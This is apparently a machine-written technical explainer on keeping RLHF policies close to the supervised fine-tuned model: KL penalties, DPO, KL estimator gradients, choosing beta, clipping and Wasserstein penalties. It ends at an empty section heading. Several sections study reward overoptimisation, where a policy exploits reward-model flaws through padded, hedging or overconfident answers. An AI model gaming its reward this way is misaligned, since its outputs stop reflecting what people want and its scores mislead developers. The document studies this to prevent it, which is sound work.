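# Keeping reinforcement learning from human feedback close to the supervised fine-tuned model

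## What is anchored, and why

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and therefore, token by token, to each possible answer to a prompt. People compare answers in pairs, a second network learns from the comparisons to score any answer, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. RLHF usually starts from a model that has already learned from example answers by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and most developers take steps to keep the result close to that model. Anchoring is any method of doing this, whether it acts on the model's output probabilities, its gradients or its weights.

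Anchoring limits the score that training is meant to raise. Developers accept this because the score is an imperfect measure of what people want, and because training can erase abilities that the model had at the start.

### One prompt through the pipeline

The process begins with a base model, a network with weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ that has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. It can continue almost any text, but it often fails to answer a request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked the base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned a list of further story prompts.

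*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a simpler request, "Do you know who the South African president is?", from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many models. In supervised fine-tuning, a person writes a good answer to a question like this one, and training raises the probability of each token in that answer. The InstructGPT team did this with about 13,000 prompts. This produces the SFT model, with weights $\theta_{\text{sft}}$.

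Writing example answers is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better, so the next step is to collect comparisons. In the PRISM case, one answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and advised the reader to check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers at a time, so one ranking gave up to 36 pairs.

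These pairs train the reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model whose last layer now puts out a single number $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the choices:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. A lead of one point means people should choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences in score matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

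A single pair does not show why the labeler preferred one answer. The preferred answer about South Africa is correct, but it is also longer and more cautious than the rejected one. Many pairs together remove much of this ambiguity, except where better answers also tend to be longer or more cautious. The InstructGPT reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in their training data and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. Labelers agreed with one another at roughly the same rate, so part of the error comes from human disagreement, which no reward model could remove.

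In the last step the model in training, now called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It samples an answer to the prompt, and the reward model scores it. Because the answer consists of discrete tokens, no derivative runs from the score back through the sampling to the weights. The policy gradient gets round this:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

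$J$ is the average reward, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, and $b(x)$ is a baseline, roughly the expected score for prompt $x$. The update makes answers that score above the baseline more probable and those below it less probable, in proportion to the difference. The REINFORCE algorithm applies this formula almost directly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which the InstructGPT team used, estimates the baseline with a separate critic network and limits how far one update can move the policy. This limit does not anchor the policy to the supervised fine-tuned model, because it measures distance from a slightly earlier policy, and many small updates can add up to a large change.

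The formula does not include the SFT model, which only sets the policy's starting point. Training then pushes the policy only towards a higher score. The usual remedy, already used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), is a KL penalty. The penalty is the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model.

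### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same KL-penalised objective and show that its best policy determines the reward, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. The reward of an answer is then $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for it and the reference model's. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, the prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy alone:

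$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big)\Big], \qquad d_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} \;\text{ for } i = w, l$$

The DPO loss includes the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so DPO has an anchor even though the code has no separate penalty. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how far the policy must move to reach a given reward margin between the two answers. For a margin of 2, the difference between the log-ratios has to reach 4 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

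DPO is often run offline, on a fixed set of preference pairs, without sampling from the policy. The loss then compares the policy with the reference only on the answers in that dataset, whereas PPO compares them on answers sampled from the current policy.

### Lost abilities

Preference training can damage skills that its prompts never exercise, because the same weights serve many tasks. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) described the broader worry that alignment might impose a "tax" on performance. For a policy that starts from an SFT model, the alignment tax is any loss of the SFT model's abilities during preference training.

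Ouyang and colleagues saw such losses when they ran PPO on customers' prompts. Scores fell on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and French-to-English translation, while labelers preferred the new model's answers. However, they compared against GPT-3, the base model, so the drop can include damage from supervised fine-tuning as well. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the loss in a way that suits anchoring better, as the reference model's average score on a set of general benchmarks minus the policy's average on the same set.

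A benchmark average can hide losses in individual abilities, so checking whether an anchor protects them requires looking at each one separately. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, ran ordinary DPO on an SFT model with 1.8 billion parameters. The benchmark average was 41.8 both before and after, but the score on agent tasks fell from 70.8 to 67.5 and reading comprehension fell from 52.2 to 50.8, while other scores rose.

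### Scores that stop meaning anything

The other reason for anchoring is that the reward model's scores are most reliable for answers like those it was trained on. In the InstructGPT work, most of its training pairs came from SFT models. As the policy moves away from the SFT model, it writes answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Some of these score high because they are good and others because the reward model is wrong, and the policy gradient makes both more probable. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) therefore used a KL term both to preserve variety in the policy's output and to keep that output close to the reward model's training data. When they weakened the penalty enough, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

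Reward overoptimisation is the point past which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it in nearly these words, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how it progresses.

An anchor limits how far a policy can exploit a flaw, but it cannot correct one that was in the labels from the beginning. Padded answers are an everyday example. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT, which was trained with a KL penalty throughout, what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed the ball's size, weight and density among the unpredictable factors, and said only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers suspect that their instructions led to the hedging. They had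 told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, so labelers may have favoured answers that hedge, and the reward model may have learned that preference.

Length alone can have the same effect. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators unconsciously mistake longer answers for more thorough ones. Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on summaries that people had edited to improve them. When the edits made a summary shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges chose it 76.4% of the time.

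Not all reward models still favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models on correct solutions to school mathematics problems, each in a concise version and a wordy one nearly three times as long. An older model scored the wordy version higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against length bias, scored it lower, sometimes below a concise wrong answer. All five also scored a confident wrong answer above the same answer with an admission of doubt, so the hedging in the pumpkin reply might now lower its score.

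Fixing the flaws one by one does not obviously remove the need for an anchor. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model with a reward that deducted points for length. Answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. Without the length penalty, neither the overconfidence nor the drop in accuracy occurred. The run included a KL penalty with $\beta$ at 0.02, which did not prevent these problems, so having an anchor does not guarantee that it is strong enough or of the right kind.

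To measure the alignment tax, one compares the abilities of the SFT model and the policy on benchmarks unrelated to the preference data. Detecting overoptimisation, where the reward scores become unreliable, instead requires people, or another judge that did not supply the reward, to assess the policy's own answers. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* measures alignment quality by accuracy on held-out preference pairs. This accuracy is easier to obtain but is weaker evidence about overoptimisation, because the policy did not write those answers and may now write quite different ones. Similarly, Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful repair to a reward model from one that has moved the bias elsewhere.

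### Four places for an anchor

An anchor can act on the output distribution, as the KL penalty and the DPO loss do. The weights can then change freely as long as the policy's probabilities stay close to the reference model's on the answers covered in training. If no training prompt asks for a translation, the penalty does not directly measure the loss of that skill. This may be why Ouyang and colleagues could not fully restore the SQuAD and DROP scores by raising the KL coefficient, which also markedly lowered the reward.

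Keeping a frozen reference model adds modest overhead. In *NeMo-Aligner*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe PPO training at NVIDIA with four models: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the frozen reference. They kept the reference weights in CPU memory and swapped them in when needed. With a 70-billion-parameter policy on their smallest setup, a training step took 53.7 seconds, including 35.8 seconds to generate the answers and 4.0 seconds to calculate log-probabilities.

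Training can anchor the model by adding a second term to the reward gradient, computed on text the model should still be able to produce. The choice of text determines which abilities this term protects. Ouyang and colleagues used pretraining text, alongside the KL penalty.

The remaining two places are in the weights. The SFT delta is the change that supervised fine-tuning made to them:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{sft}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

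The vector $\tau$ records how far, and in which direction, supervised fine-tuning moved each of the model's weights. It gives training a direction to follow as well as a point to stay near. Online merging, the method of Lu and colleagues, combines each optimiser step with a small share of $\tau$ before applying it. Weight interpolation leaves training unchanged and takes a weighted average of the SFT model's weights and the trained policy's afterwards. Neither method requires a reference model's probabilities or directly measures how changing the weights affects the model's answers.

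| Where the anchor acts | Method | What it must store | What it must compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output distribution | KL penalty, DPO loss | Frozen reference model, or its log-probabilities if the answers are fixed | A reference forward pass over each answer |
| Gradient | Supervised gradient added to the reward gradient | Supervised or pretraining data | An extra forward and backward pass on that data |
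| Each weight update | Online merging | A copy of the SFT delta, as large as the model | A weight-by-weight combination at every step |
| Final weights | Weight interpolation | A second checkpoint, the SFT model | One weighted average for each mixing ratio tried |

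## Setting the KL penalty against the SFT model

For one prompt $x$, the KL penalty gives training the following quantity to maximise:

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

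Training averages $J$ over the prompts. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen SFT model, although some developers replace the reference as training goes on. Both averages in $J$ are over the policy's own answers, so the penalty is large if the policy often gives an answer that the SFT model would almost never give.

### The best policy for a given beta

If the policy could take any form at all, the best one would have an exact formula. Writing the averages as sums over answers and putting everything under one logarithm gives

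$$J = -\beta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $J$ is highest when the policy equals $\pi^*$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states this as a theorem. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert calls $\pi^*$ the "reward-tilted reference". It is the SFT model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

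Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The SFT model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. At $\beta=1$ the products are $0.6$, $0.3e \approx 0.815$ and $0.1e^3 \approx 2.009$, which add up to $Z \approx 3.424$. Dividing by $Z$ gives the third row below.

| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
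| SFT model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 0 |
| $\beta=3$ | 0.465 | 0.324 | 0.211 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.587 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 | 2.30 |

For a given $\beta$, the formula gives the same policy whether C's score of 3 is correct or a mistake by the reward model. If the score is correct, $\beta=3$ gives up most of the available improvement. If it is a mistake, the policy at $\beta=1$ produces C 59% of the time, compared with 10% for the SFT model.

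The KL coefficient $\beta$ has the same units as the reward. If one answer scores $\beta$ points higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies the SFT model's odds in its favor by $e$, about 2.7. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value that worked with one reward model is a poor guide for another whose scores are more spread out. The SFT model also limits the policy, since an answer to which it gives zero probability keeps zero probability at any positive $\beta$.

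### The combined gradient

In practice the policy is a network, and training reaches $\pi^*$ only approximately, by following a gradient. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be an answer's log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for it and the reference model's. Differentiating the sum that defines $J$ gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \big(r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell(x,y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta\sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

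The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, what remains is an ordinary policy gradient with an adjusted reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell(x,y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

At the best policy for $\beta=1$ in the example, the adjusted rewards are $0+1.231$ for A, $1+0.231$ for B and $3-1.769$ for C. All three equal $\log Z = 1.231$, so no answer has an adjusted reward above the average, and the gradient is zero.

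At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so the penalty contributes nothing and the first step follows the reward alone. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the divergence is approximately quadratic:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\big]$$

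$F$ is the Fisher information matrix at the SFT weights, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction of change. The gradient of the penalty is then about $\beta F\delta$, which grows in proportion to the distance from the SFT weights. If the reward gradient stays roughly constant nearby, halving $\beta$ doubles the distance at which the two gradients balance and quadruples the KL. In the example, reducing $\beta$ from 3 to 1 should therefore multiply the KL by nine. The actual factor is twelve, because the policy has moved too far for the approximation to be accurate.

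In training, $F$ is an average over the training prompts, so a weight change $\delta$ that affects only other prompts has $F\delta=0$ and incurs no KL penalty.

### Token by token, in the reward or in the loss

Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so training estimates the penalty from the answers it samples. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, which makes its log-ratio a sum:

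$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots+\ell_T$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio for token $t$, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In the usual PPO set-up, each token receives a reward of $-\beta$ times its log-ratio, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the SFT model gives it 0.2, the log-ratio is 0.92, which at $\beta=0.05$ adds $-0.046$ to the reward. With the two probabilities swapped, it would add $+0.046$. An estimate of the divergence from a single sample can therefore be negative, although the true average cannot.

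The KL penalty can go in the reward or in the loss, and the choice can change the gradient completely. A penalty in the reward is treated as a constant that multiplies $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. In the loss, the penalty is an estimate of the KL, and automatic differentiation computes its gradient. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, made placing the penalty in the loss popular.

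The reason is that the policy appears twice in the average that defines the KL: in the quantity averaged and in the distribution of the samples. For any estimate $k$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

Automatic differentiation does not propagate gradients through the sampling, so a penalty in the loss yields only the term with $\nabla k$. Putting the penalty in the reward instead yields only the term with $k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$.

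### Three estimators and their gradients

Most code uses one of three estimators, which John Schulman set out in a blog post. With $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ they are

$$k_1=-\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\log\rho$$

The plain log-ratio, $k_1$, averages exactly to the KL but varies a lot from sample to sample. The squared version, $k_2$, is never negative but is biased. $k_3$ is also never negative. It adds $\rho-1$ to $k_1$, which usually reduces the noise and leaves the average correct because $\rho$ averages one over the policy's samples. $k_3$ therefore looks like the obvious choice for measuring KL.

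As losses the three behave quite differently. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla k_1=\nabla\log\pi_\theta,\qquad \nabla k_2=-\log\rho\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta,\qquad \nabla k_3=(1-\rho)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$$

The table applies these formulas to the example policy at $\beta=1$, whose true KL is 0.77. The weights are the factors in front of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and a positive weight makes the answer less likely.

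| | Average value | Standard deviation | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Average gradient as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.77 | 1.24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Zero |
| $k_2$ | 1.06 | 0.65 | −1.23 | −0.23 | 1.77 | That of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as intended |
| $k_3$ | 0.77 | 0.42 | −2.42 | −0.26 | 0.83 | That of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the opposite KL |

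With $k_1$ in the loss, the penalty's gradient does not depend on the reference model. Training lowers the probability of every sampled answer with equal weight, and because probabilities must sum to one, these updates cancel on average and leave only noise. The penalty therefore does nothing to keep the model close to the reference, even though a developer who logs $k_1$ would see a correct KL value.

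Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, argue that even the partial success of $k_3$ is an accident, because its whole anchoring effect comes from a term included only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant $a$ gives $-\log\rho+a(\rho-1)$. The average is still the correct KL, but the gradient, when this expression is used as a loss, is $a$ times that of the opposite KL.

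The opposite KL has its minimum at the SFT model too, so it does anchor the policy, but it balances the reward at a different place. Its best policy is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/(m-r)$, where the constant $m$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For the three answers at $\beta=1$ that gives about 0.19, 0.14 and 0.67, where the intended penalty gives 0.175, 0.238 and 0.587. With a weak penalty the two part further. At $\beta=0.1$ the opposite KL still leaves A and B 3.5% of the answers between them, and the intended KL leaves them less than one in a hundred million. (The names are a trap. Most of this literature calls the intended divergence "reverse KL", while Tang and Munos use that name for the opposite one.)

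Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compare the $k_3$ weight, $1-\rho$, with the correct weight, $-\log\rho$. The first is a first-order approximation of the second near $\rho=1$, but a poor one when $\rho$ is far from 1 in either direction. An answer that the policy gives 100 times as often as the SFT model should get a weight of 4.6 but gets 0.99. An answer that the policy gives 100 times less often should get −4.6 but gets −99. The pull toward the SFT model is therefore too weak on answers the policy has come to overuse, which is where exploiting a reward model would show up, and it can be far too strong on answers the policy has nearly abandoned. Liu and colleagues recommend using $k_1$ in the reward or $k_2$ in the loss, which have the same average gradient when the samples come from the current policy.

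Using $k_3$ in the reward is worse than either. Its average gradient is the gradient of the intended KL minus that of the KL in the opposite direction. Close to the SFT model, both gradients are about $F\delta$, so they nearly cancel and leave almost no pull toward the SFT model. Farther away, the penalty can push the policy in the wrong direction. In the example, the penalty is higher for A (1.19), which the policy already gives far less often than the SFT model, than for C (0.94), which it gives nearly six times as often.

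### What the biases do in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They tried both $k_1$ and $k_3$ in the reward and in the loss. With $k_3$ in the reward, accuracy collapsed partly or completely at every $\beta$. With $k_1$ in the loss, some runs became unstable, including every Llama run except the one at $\beta = 0.1$. Training went smoothly with $k_3$ in the loss and with $k_1$ in the reward.

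Of the two stable versions, $k_1$ in the reward did better than $k_3$ in the loss for both models. For Qwen at $\beta=0.05$, the relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of training. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. Only the Qwen results therefore suggest that the correct gradient helps mainly outside the training domain. Shah and colleagues also put the penalty in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient for either estimator, and this too beat $k_3$ in the loss.

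Tang and Munos had found almost no difference in a similar experiment, in which they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH prompts. In the direct comparison, with $\beta$ at 0.001, $k_3$ in the loss produced nearly the same curve of reward against KL as the correct gradient. They attribute this to the policy staying close to the reference, where the two divergences nearly coincide. But they measured training reward, while Shah and colleagues measured accuracy on separate test questions, so the results do not flatly contradict each other. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one that it started far from, the correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while $k_3$ in the loss made little progress.

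The same experiment showed an error in differentiating a separate KL loss at each token. An early token influences which tokens follow, and therefore their penalties, but the token-level gradient omits this influence. The full gradient weights each token's $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer, and it reduced the KL faster than the best token-level loss.

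All these experiments used either rewards from checking an answer or no reward at all. They show how well an implementation enforces the penalty, but give little evidence about how large the penalty should be with a learned reward model. In the MATH runs, a smaller $\beta$ gave higher accuracy, as expected when the reward has few errors to exploit.

In large training runs, the samples often come from a slightly older copy of the policy, and none of the four versions then gives an unbiased gradient for whole answers. The standard correction multiplies each term by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the older copy's. PPO applies such a ratio to everything in the reward, but Liu and colleagues find that code with the penalty in the loss commonly leaves it out. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works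 out which weighting each variant needs. If the code also differentiates through the ratio, $k_3$ in the loss gives the intended gradient for each token. This works even on fresh samples, where the ratio equals one, because the ratio's derivative supplies the missing term of the product rule. For whole answers, the ratio is a product over hundreds of tokens and becomes very noisy.

Uncorrected penalties can still be useful. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an arithmetic game with asynchrony levels (the lag between sampling and training) of 5, 10 and 20. Training was stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss at $\beta=0.005$, but unstable without a penalty.

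By 2026 the derivations were widely accepted. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) obtains the same three gradients, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid that reports the value of $k_3$ but passes back the gradient of $k_2$. Yet *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons published in November, finds that nearly every GRPO implementation still uses $k_3$ in the loss. It recommends recording the estimator and its placement with every result, and putting the penalty in the reward until libraries adopt the corrected version. To put the penalty in the reward in the veRL library, for example, users set `use_kl_in_reward` to true and `kl_penalty` to "kl".

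### Choosing beta

The simplest choice is a fixed coefficient, $\beta$. Lambert gives 0.05 as the current value in open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, and notes that many recipes with automatically checked rewards have no KL term. A fixed $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of KL but does not determine the total KL. If the reward model or prompt set produces larger differences in score, training will lead to more KL at the same $\beta$.

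Rescaling the reward also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. GRPO divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation before adding the separate KL term. Where that deviation is 0.5, a nominal $\beta$ of 0.05 acts like 0.025 on the original reward scale.

A sweep trains the policy with several values of $\beta$ and compares the results. The developer has to compare the runs on independent ratings and ability benchmarks, because the average reward at the best policy always rises as $\beta$ falls, as it did from 0.96 to 2.00 to 3.00 in the example. Choosing by reward would therefore always select the smallest $\beta$, and so the weakest KL penalty.

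The third option is to fix the amount of KL and let the price vary. The 2019 paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* did this with a feedback controller:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=(1+0.1\,e)\,\beta,\qquad e=\max\big(-0.2,\ \min(0.2,\ D/D^*-1)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the measured KL and $D^*$ is the target. Suppose the target is 6, the measured KL is 9 and $\beta$ is 0.05. The relative error is 0.5, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and the new $\beta$ is $0.05\times1.02=0.051$. No single update can change $\beta$ by more than 2%, so doubling it takes about 35 updates. If the policy diverges suddenly, the KL can rise far above the target before $\beta$ is large enough to bring it back.

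The controller makes runs comparable, since different random seeds end at about the same KL, but developers still have to choose the target. The KL of an answer is a sum over tokens, so a target that suited short summaries will be tight for long replies. Developers have largely gone back to fixed penalty coefficients, and the widely used TRL library has removed its adaptive controller. Lambert advises watching the KL curve with either method, because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

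### Clipping the log-ratio

Even with the right gradient, a few samples can dominate the estimate. If the policy gives an answer to which the SFT model assigns almost no probability, that answer's log-ratio may be many times the average. A common remedy is to clip every log-ratio to between $-c$ and $c$ for some threshold $c$. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse how clipping affects the objective.

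With $n$ prompts and $K$ sampled answers to each, they bound the gap between the measured objective and the one the developer really cares about. One part of the bound is sampling error, which grows with the threshold as $(1+2\beta c)\,\alpha$, where

$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\eta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\eta)}{2nK}}$$

and $\eta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Another part is the bias from clipping, $\beta$ times the average amount cut off, which shrinks as $c$ grows. A third part comes from errors of the reward model and does not depend on $c$. More data reduces the sampling error but leaves the clipping bias where it was.

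Raising the threshold $c$ slightly increases the sampling error by $2\beta\alpha$ and reduces the bias by $\beta$ times the share of samples beyond the threshold. The best threshold therefore clips a share $2\alpha$ of the samples, whatever $\beta$ is. With four answers per prompt and $\eta=0.05$, it clips the most extreme 14% of log-ratios for 1,000 prompts and 4.4% for 10,000. With four answers per prompt and fewer than 20 prompts, the rule sets the threshold to zero, which removes the penalty and suggests how pessimistic the bound is.

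Tang and colleagues support the clipping rule with proofs but no training runs, and their bound concerns the evaluation of a given policy. In training, clipping also caps the penalty on any answer. With $\beta$ at 0.05 and $c$ at 10, the cap is half a point of reward, and the policy may benefit from exploiting without limit any reward-model flaw that adds more than that. In the three-answer example at $\beta=1$, a strict threshold of 1 raises the optimal probability of C from 0.587 to at least 0.89. Clipping reduces noise in the estimate but weakens the penalty on the answers that have moved furthest from the SFT model.

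### A penalty that knows which tokens are similar

The KL divergence compares each token's probability under the policy only with that same token's probability under the SFT model. Suppose the SFT model, describing a picture, gives "cat" 0.8, "kitten" 0.1 and "table" 0.1. One policy moves 0.5 from "cat" to "kitten", and a second moves the same amount from "cat" to "table". Both have a KL of 0.78, although only the second has changed what the answer means.

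*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest total movement of probability between tokens that turns one distribution into the other, where each amount moved is multiplied by the distance between the two tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the reference model. For example, one policy might shift 0.5 of the probability from "cat" to "kitten", and another might shift the same amount from "cat" to "table". If "kitten" is 0.2 away from "cat" and "table" is 1 away, the two policies are at distances 0.1 and 0.5 from the reference model.

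An exact calculation at every token would be far too slow for a full vocabulary. Na and colleagues add an entropy term that smooths the problem so that the Sinkhorn algorithm can solve it. The algorithm rescales the rows and columns of a matrix in turn until they match the two distributions. The row factors yield a number $\phi$ for each token, and $-\beta\phi$ replaces the per-token KL penalty in the reward. The rest of PPO is unchanged. The calculation keeps only the 128 most probable tokens of each model and the 512 nearest neighbours of each token. A training step takes 2.5% longer than with KL.

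The first tests of the method used Gemma-2B, with GPT-4 comparing answers to 50 prompts in each of five rounds and $\beta$ chosen separately for each penalty. On summaries of Reddit posts, the Wasserstein policy beat the SFT model in 92% of comparisons, and the KL policy did so in 85%. Compared directly, the Wasserstein policy beat the KL policy 61% of the time on summaries and 62% on dialogue. Training with the Wasserstein penalty was also stable over a wider range of $\beta$ than training with the other divergences tested. With five Sinkhorn rounds instead of ten, however, the Wasserstein policy's win rate against the KL policy on summaries fell to 33%.

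The advantage was smaller on other models, at 56% on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat and 53% on Gemma-7B. If the Gemma-7B figure also rests on about 250 judgements, its standard error is roughly three percentage points, so it is hard to distinguish from a tie. A 7-billion-parameter CodeGemma model solved 8.8% of programming problems with the Wasserstein penalty, 8.3% with the KL penalty and 7.8% before reinforcement learning.

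Some of the gain may come from constraining the model less tightly. After scaling by each method's chosen $\beta$, the Wasserstein penalty tracked the KL penalty closely but tended to be smaller. The main comparisons use the best run of each method and do not match runs by how far they moved from the SFT model. GPT-4's preference for an answer also does not measure which of the SFT model's other abilities survived. Distance between embeddings is an imperfect measure of difference in meaning. Two digits may have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts, so swapping one for the other can make a correct date wrong while adding very little to the penalty.

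## Choosing and updating the reference model

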